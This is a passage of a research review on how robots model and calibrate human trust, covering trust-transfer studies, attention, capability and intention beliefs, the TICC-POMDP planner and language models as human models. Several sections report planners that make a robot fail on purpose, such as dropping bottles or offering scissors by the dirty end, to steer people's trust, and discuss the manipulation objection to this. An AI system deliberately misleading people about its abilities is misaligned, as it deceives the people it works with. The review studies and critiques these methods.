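The correction in the hybrid model was sometimes large even when the Bayesian change was close to zero. When the group removed the Bayesian part and kept only the correction, predictions got worse, possibly because there was too little data to learn the whole update. Soh and colleagues take this to suggest that trust "is not purely Bayesian".

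That may well be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. The correction makes up for any fault in the model, including faults that have nothing to do with Bayes' rule. The model assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations, that word vectors determine which tasks are alike, and that a rating of 6 out of 7 means a probability of 0.83. A person who followed Bayes' rule perfectly but started with unusual expectations would appear non-Bayesian under the model. The correction also improved predictions only slightly, except on new driving tasks, where the error fell from 0.186 to 0.163.

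The word vectors cause a more obvious failure. The group gave the model a history in which the robot had navigated around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. The model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". That phrase shares most of its words with ordinary navigation tasks, and the features contain nothing about distance or physics. Better descriptions could fix this without changing the rest of the method, and later researchers tried large language models on the same data.

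Even the sensible predictions go beyond the evidence, because no participant had a mixed history like that one. Each saw either two successes or two failures, both from one group of tasks. The data therefore cannot show how people weigh a success against a later failure, which a home robot would need to account for within its first day. The models also update only when a task is finished, although other researchers have found that trust can change during a task. Participants also had nothing at stake. Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, similarly criticizes the study for concentrating on the robot's performance and leaving out how vulnerable the user is.

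### When people are not watching

All three models assume that the person sees every outcome. Participants in the experiment had little else to look at, but people use robots so that they can do other things. In a short report from Soh's group, *Modeling the Interplay of Trust and Attention in HRI*, Bodala, Kok and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people have other work.

The researchers recruited 48 licensed drivers but used data from only 36, mostly because of eye-tracker faults. Participants sat in a simulated self-driving car that met hazards such as a crossing cyclist or an oncoming vehicle that swerved. In the first phase they could only report the hazards, and in the second they could take over. Many also had arithmetic problems to solve for points on a second screen, and they lost points for crashes and missed hazards. After each hazard, participants rated their trust from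 0 to 100.

In the fitted model, people who trusted the car more went on to watch it less, and a heavier workload also reduced attention. Trust and attention together affected whether people took over. This could make over-trust hard to correct, because a driver who trusts the car too much looks away and misses the mistakes that should lower their trust. A robot that assumes its partner saw the mistake will underestimate how much the partner trusts it.

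The evidence that trust reduces attention is limited. Bodala and colleagues varied workload but not trust, so the claim depends on the structure they gave their model. The model also predicted takeovers only modestly well, scoring 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Goubard and Demiris instead infer trust from visual attention in *Cognitive modelling of visual attention captures trust dynamics in human-robot collaboration*. Any such method has to account for workload, since a busy person may look away from a robot they do not trust.

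### Later predictors

More recent studies have followed people for longer and paid more attention to how they differ. Most of these studies concern trust in a single kind of task and use new data, so their accuracy cannot be compared with the figures above.

Alzahrani tested a trust model over repeated sessions of people playing games with a robot, and found that the model's estimates were related to both questionnaire scores and the session. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* includes a useful check on the idea of trust as a hidden state. The estimated probability of high trust corresponded well to the median of people's ratings. However, the comparison used averages over three trials, which smooth out much of the variation a robot would face with one person at one moment.

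People also differ in how they react to the same events. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a separate model to each supervisor in a study of 51 people. It classed the trust dynamics of about 59% as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic, and treats these patterns as confirmation that some people respond symmetrically to good and bad performance and others do not. The optimistic group was only about four people, so its share is very uncertain. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) used people's behaviour in a pouring task to predict which robot movements they would prefer on grounds of trust, and found that the most informative cues varied from person to person. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared existing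 trust models with a new one for teams of several people and several robots, and concluded that no single model suits every project.

Soh's models could account for differences between people, for example by giving each person their own pseudo-observations or their own rate of learning from failure. The 2018 data are too limited for this because each person saw only two demonstrations in each setting, and these were either both successes or both failures.

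## Trust as beliefs about capability and intention

The models described so far treat trust as a judgement of how well the robot will perform. But a passenger may be sure that a self-driving car can handle heavy traffic and still take the wheel, because they think it will neglect safety to arrive sooner. A model that represents trust as a single number, or as a function of the task, cannot distinguish this doubt about the car's intentions from doubt about its driving ability.

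In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala, Soh and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately. Inferred capability is the person's estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed. Inferred intention is the person's estimate of what the robot is trying to achieve, which in this study mostly meant how much risk it would accept.

### The drone study

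The group recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk to play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, the drone could go to one of two locations, and the participant either let it decide or gave up points (3 in the published example) to take control. The researchers told 200 participants that their partner was a robot and the other 200 that it was another player, though everyone played with the same software.

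The drone had high or low capability and either sought or avoided risk, which made four versions. When searching for targets, the capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. The poor one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The drone's attitude to risk came from a formula for how much it values x points:

U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

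Here α is 0.8 for the cautious drone and −0.2 for the risk-taking one. Suppose, using invented point values, that one location offers a guaranteed 5 points and the other a 66% chance of 7, an average of 4.6. The cautious drone values the two options at 1.23 and 0.82, so it takes the guaranteed 5. The risk-taking drone values them at 8.6 and 10.1, so it chooses the gamble.

Participants first played five rounds of searching and saw each outcome. They then played three rounds of mapping and three of fire-fighting without seeing any outcomes. Mapping needed the same ability as searching (flying and taking photographs in various weather), but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy, with equal risk at both locations. Fire-fighting needed a new ability but, like searching, offered a choice between safer and riskier locations. If people hold separate beliefs about capability and risk-taking,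 the first should carry over better to mapping and the second to fire-fighting.

The main results come from the 200 people who thought they had a robot partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones at 0.52 for capability and the poor ones at 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones at 0.66 for risk and the cautious ones at 0.42. The next table gives the average difference between a person's ratings for searching and for each later task, so a smaller number means more transfer.

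| Rating | Searching to mapping | Searching to fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Inferred intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Both rows fit the prediction (p = 0.02 for capability and p < 0.01 for intention), although Xie and colleagues state the intention result backwards in one sentence. The capability difference is only 3 points out of 100. The intention difference is larger, but some of it may be due to the researchers rewording their questions to suit each task.

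Both beliefs were associated with reported trust. In the fitted model, trust is about 0.21 + 0.42 × capability + 0.18 × intention. The model predicts about 0.21 more trust from someone who rates the drone's capability 0.5 higher, and 0.09 more for the same difference in intention. Intention here is mostly a rating of how much risk the drone takes, so the 0.18 coefficient means that people reported slightly more trust in a drone they thought took more risk, and does not measure whether they shared its aims.

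Shared aims affected whether people delegated decisions to the drone. The percentages below are the chance that a typical participant lets a drone of medium capability (0.5) decide, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Participant's own choice | Drone seems cautious (0.2) | Drone seems risk-taking (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer location | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier location | 48% | 77% |

The same belief about the drone therefore makes one person more likely to rely on it and another less likely. The scoring may explain part of this difference more simply than trust does. People lose points for taking control, so they have no reason to do it when they expect the drone to go where they would have sent it anyway.

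A model using only reported trust predicted delegation much worse than the full model did. Its Akaike information criterion (lower is better) was 82 points higher, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. However, the full model also included the participant's own preferred option, which is not a belief about the robot.

The coefficients also suggest that the trust rating captures nearly everything about the drone's ability that affected the decision, but leaves out how the drone's attitude to risk compares with the participant's own. The full model uses capability, intention and the part of reported trust that those two do not explain. Rewriting the model in terms of the trust rating itself changes the weight on capability to 0.94 − 2.46 × 0.42, or about −0.1, which is close to zero.

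People who thought they were playing with another person reported more trust than those who thought they had a robot partner, but they did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

### Learning each other's abilities

Xie and colleagues concluded that robots should calibrate people's beliefs about capability and intention as well as their general trust. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), Lee, Fong and colleagues, again with Soh, built a planner that does part of this, called the TICC-POMDP (Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration). It is meant for a robot that helps someone who cannot tell it what they want, such as a shopper whose list the robot cannot see.

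The hidden part of the model's state contains the person's goal, the person's abilities, and the person's belief about the robot's abilities. The "intent" in the model's name is the person's goal, which the robot infers. The model does not represent what the person thinks the robot is trying to do, the belief that reported trust did not capture in the drone study.

A robot that misjudges someone's abilities can also misread their goal. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two shopping lists, only one of which includes cleaning fluid. It expects a shopper who needs the fluid to pick it up with probability 1/2 on each turn, and a shopper who doesn't need it never to pick it up. After three turns in which the shopper doesn't pick up the fluid, the robot lowers the probability of the list that includes it from 1/2 to 1/9. But if the shopper can't pick up the bottle, those three turns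 are not evidence about the list, and the probability should have stayed at 1/2.

The model estimates ability by counting. For each action, it keeps a number of successes and a number of failures, and the estimated chance of success is

successes / (successes + failures)

If the counts start at one success and one failure, the estimate is 1/2. Two more successes and one more failure bring the counts to three and two, and the estimate to 3/5. The robot keeps such counts for the person's abilities. It keeps a second set for what the person believes about the robot, and assumes that the person updates it in the same way.

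To encourage the robot to correct that belief, Lee and colleagues added a calibration reward, which measures how far the believed chances overlap with the true ones. If the person believes that the robot succeeds 60% of the time and the true figure is 80%, the overlap is

min(0.6, 0.8) + min(0.4, 0.2) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the reward equals one minus the gap between the two success rates. A person who believes that the robot never fails would also score 0.8. The reward therefore penalizes over-trust and under-trust equally, although over-trust may be far more dangerous when the object is breakable or harmful.

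The reward also partly addresses the objection that the trust-POMDP is manipulative, which arose because its robot dropped bottles on purpose to make people guard the wine glass. Because the TICC-POMDP counts each action separately, a robot can lower people's confidence in its handling of one object without affecting their confidence in its handling of others. It also loses calibration reward if it makes people doubt an ability it has. This discourages deception but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough gain in the task could outweigh the loss.

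The robot can replace the deliberate failures in its list of actions with a gesture. In the experiment, it hovered its hand above a packet of sweets that it could not pick up. The model counts each gesture as one failure, though real people may understand it at once or not at all. If the person starts with counts of one success and one failure, their belief that the robot can pick up sweets falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one gesture and to 1/4 after two. The true chance is zero, so its overlap with the person's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and then to 0.75.

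The assumption that people update as Bayesians has other weaknesses. Counting successes and failures gives the same estimate whatever their order, but Chen and colleagues found signs that early successes matter more. It also treats what people learn about one object as irrelevant to every other object, despite the group's own evidence of trust transfer. The group had already argued in that work that trust is not purely Bayesian.

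### The shopping experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the planner with a real Fetch robot and 28 people. Half of the people worked with a standard planner instead, which inferred the goal but had no model of anyone's abilities and no calibration reward. In each of five rounds, the person and the robot had a new list of eight or nine items to fill. Each had six turns, so neither could fill the list alone. The person could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, which showed only under ultraviolet light. The person had a 50% chance of choosing a good cup, and the robot had an 80% chance.

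Participants could not pick up the cleaning fluid themselves, so the researchers excluded four people who said at the end that the robot was worse at this than they were. The exclusion was meant to remove careless answers, but it also removed people with a badly wrong belief about the robot, so it may have made participants' beliefs look better calibrated than they were.

Teams with the TICC-POMDP earned more than teams with the standard planner over the last three rounds (t(22) = 3.474, p = 0.002), a difference of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. When the rounds were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only in the fourth. Participants' beliefs about the robot also moved closer to its real abilities over the rounds. The experiment cannot show whether the gain came from the robot learning about the person or the person learning about the robot, because the standard planner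 accounted for neither.

At the end, people in the TICC-POMDP group agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot to collaborate (p = 0.037). The groups did not differ significantly on whether the robot trusted them, understood what they could do, or could infer their intentions, although the planner was designed to do the last two. With four questions, the usual correction for multiple comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The trust result does not meet it, so the evidence for more trust is weaker than the evidence for better teamwork.

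Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Show Me What You Can Do* that counting action by action also limits what people can learn, because the estimates are too tied to one task to help with another. They instead modeled people's beliefs about how far a robot's arm can reach, which matters in many tasks. Their robot demonstrates its reach by moving through places where the person underestimates it. In their study, people who watched these movements judged the robot's reach more accurately and then worked with the robot more efficiently.

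### Trust from the person's whole model of the robot

A rival account starts from everything the person believes about how the robot works. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that computational models usually reduce trust to reliability, and so miss robots that reach a goal in a baffling way or pursue the wrong goal. They assume that a person has in mind several possible robots, each with its own abilities and aims. Trust then rises with the probability that the real robot will do the job well enough:

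P(job done well) = Σ P(job done well | M) · P(M)

where M is one of the possible robots. Suppose that a person thinks it equally likely that a robot is strong, and lifts a heavy block 95% of the time, or weak, and lifts it 5% of the time. They expect it to succeed with probability 0.50. After one successful lift, they are 95% sure that it is strong, and expect the next lift to succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91. The same success also changes their expectations for every other task where strength matters, so trust transfer needs no separate rule. Trust is at the right level when the person's probability equals the robot's real one.

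Unlike the TICC-POMDP, this account can represent a person's beliefs about what the robot is trying to achieve, because the possible robots can have different goals. But it is harder to use, because someone has to specify which possible robots the person is considering.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the account on 123 people, who rated their trust before and after watching a video of a robot. The videos concerned what the robot could do (performance), how it went about a task (process), or whom it was helping (purpose). The good versions raised trust in all three cases, and watching a robot fail to lift a block lowered it. But trust also rose when the robot took a needlessly roundabout route to its goal, contrary to the prediction. Trust fell when the robot helped the rival of the participant's friend, but not significantly. Only 18 people saw that video, so the result is weak evidence about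 how much purpose matters. The rise in trust for the roundabout robot is a more serious problem for the account, since people apparently cared much more about whether it finished the job than about how.

### Language models as ready-made human models

All of these planners need a model of what the person will believe or do, which someone has to write by hand or learn from scarce data. *MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) builds this human model by starting from the robot's own learned model of the task and adding small corrections for differences in how people see and act. In a 21-person simulator study, the resulting advice reduced drivers' collisions in poor visibility.

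Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and FLAN-T5, a smaller open model. Both had already been trained on vast amounts of human writing, and Zhang and Soh used them "zero-shot", meaning without further training. They described the trust transfer experiment to the models in words and asked how a participant would rate the robot after the demonstrations.

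The OpenAI model had a mean absolute error of 0.158, against 0.159 for the hybrid model that the group had built for these data. This is impressive for a model with no special training, but its prompt included each participant's ratings from before the demonstrations. The hybrid lacked these ratings and gives everyone who saw the same events the same prediction. The ratings are useful predictors by themselves. FLAN-T5 at first tended to repeat them, and its error was 0.211, lower than that of the constant-trust model in the earlier work. When Zhang and Soh reworded the prompt, FLAN-T5's error fell to 0.165, which also shows how much the wording matters.

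Both models were poor at judging space. Zhang and Soh gave them 56 scenes in which a robot would vacuum or mop in someone's personal space and asked whether the robot would intrude. Both were wrong every time. When told to reason step by step, the OpenAI model got 15 right.

Zhang and Soh then used the language models in a planner. On the simulated table-clearing task, the best version averaged 6.17 points over 10,000 runs, the same as the trust-POMDP. The simulated partners again followed the trust-POMDP's equations, so the test showed that a language model could replace a model fitted to human data, but not that real people would behave like the simulated partners.

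Their new experiment dealt with over-trust. A robot arm passed dirty kitchen utensils to a person, who could let it continue or fetch the item themselves. It could pass a spatula, a whisk and a pair of scissors safely, but it always dropped the knife, which lost 10 points. If the person let it pass the first two, the planner had it fail on purpose with the scissors by offering the dirty end. A comparison robot did not take trust into account and never failed on purpose.

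Of the 33 people with the comparison robot, 21 let it pass the knife, compared with 9 of the 32 with the language-model planner. The average score was −4.24 with the comparison robot and −1.88 with the planner (p = 0.042). Participants watched videos and answered a survey, so none of them were near a real knife. The study also didn't test a robot that failed with the scissors regardless of what the person did. Such a robot might have done as well without any human model, since 18 of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure then stopped the robot from passing the knife.

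Five people took the whisk themselves, and the planner wrongly predicted that they would also refuse to let the robot take the knife. The robot therefore reached for the knife next, and all five let it. They explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to hold. The planner's human model identified objects only by name, so it could not account for differences between their handles.

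### Later tests

Zhang and Soh tested two language models from 2022. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared newer models with the participants in three earlier studies. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two studies, but no model did well in the third, which tested whether people judge robots and humans differently. That is a weakness for a model of trust, since Xie's participants reported more trust when they thought their partner was human.

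The largest recent test suggests that language models predict a typical person better than they reproduce the variety among people. For *InterSocialBench* (2026), Xu, Guo and colleagues asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 situations at home, then asked seven current models the same questions under each of 16 personality descriptions. The best method, a vote across GPT-5.6 Sol's 16 personalities, matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time. Random choice would match 10.3%, and even the most popular answer to each question matched only 49.1% of choices. When the questionnaire repeated a situation, 56 of 99 people chose a different action the second time.

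The person had marked only 11.7% of the model's choices as inappropriate. But with equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, while the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46. The OpenAI model in Zhang and Soh's study also gave less varied answers than people did about polite robot behaviour. A planner that uses such a model will overestimate how predictable its partner is, and so will be less likely to test that partner's trust before attempting something risky.

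Psychologists disagree about how far to take such predictions. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against using such models in place of participants, partly because different models can give substantially different answers. Both positions can be right, because a model may predict the average result of an experiment and still be wrong about the one individual a robot usually has to deal with.

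Models with visual input might avoid mistakes like the one with the whisk, but interpreting people's behavior from video is hard too. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a model handled 14 of 17 cases correctly when it used people's distance to the robot, but it described only 65 of 108 clips correctly when it had to interpret their gaze.

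Evidence from working robots is still limited. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot estimated how likely its partner was to agree to help, with a mean absolute error of 0.11 over 33 estimates. But the researchers compared each estimate with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, which the robot could have calculated directly, so the figure does not show how well the robot predicts the next answer. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) tested whether a robot that uses a language model does better when it explicitly infers its partner's goal, but with only five participants.

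Other researchers still build specialised models. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses a network of causes and effects that takes a robot's movements and other observations and predicts how competent the robot will seem and how clear its intentions will be. The robot can then look for a movement that would make a better impression.
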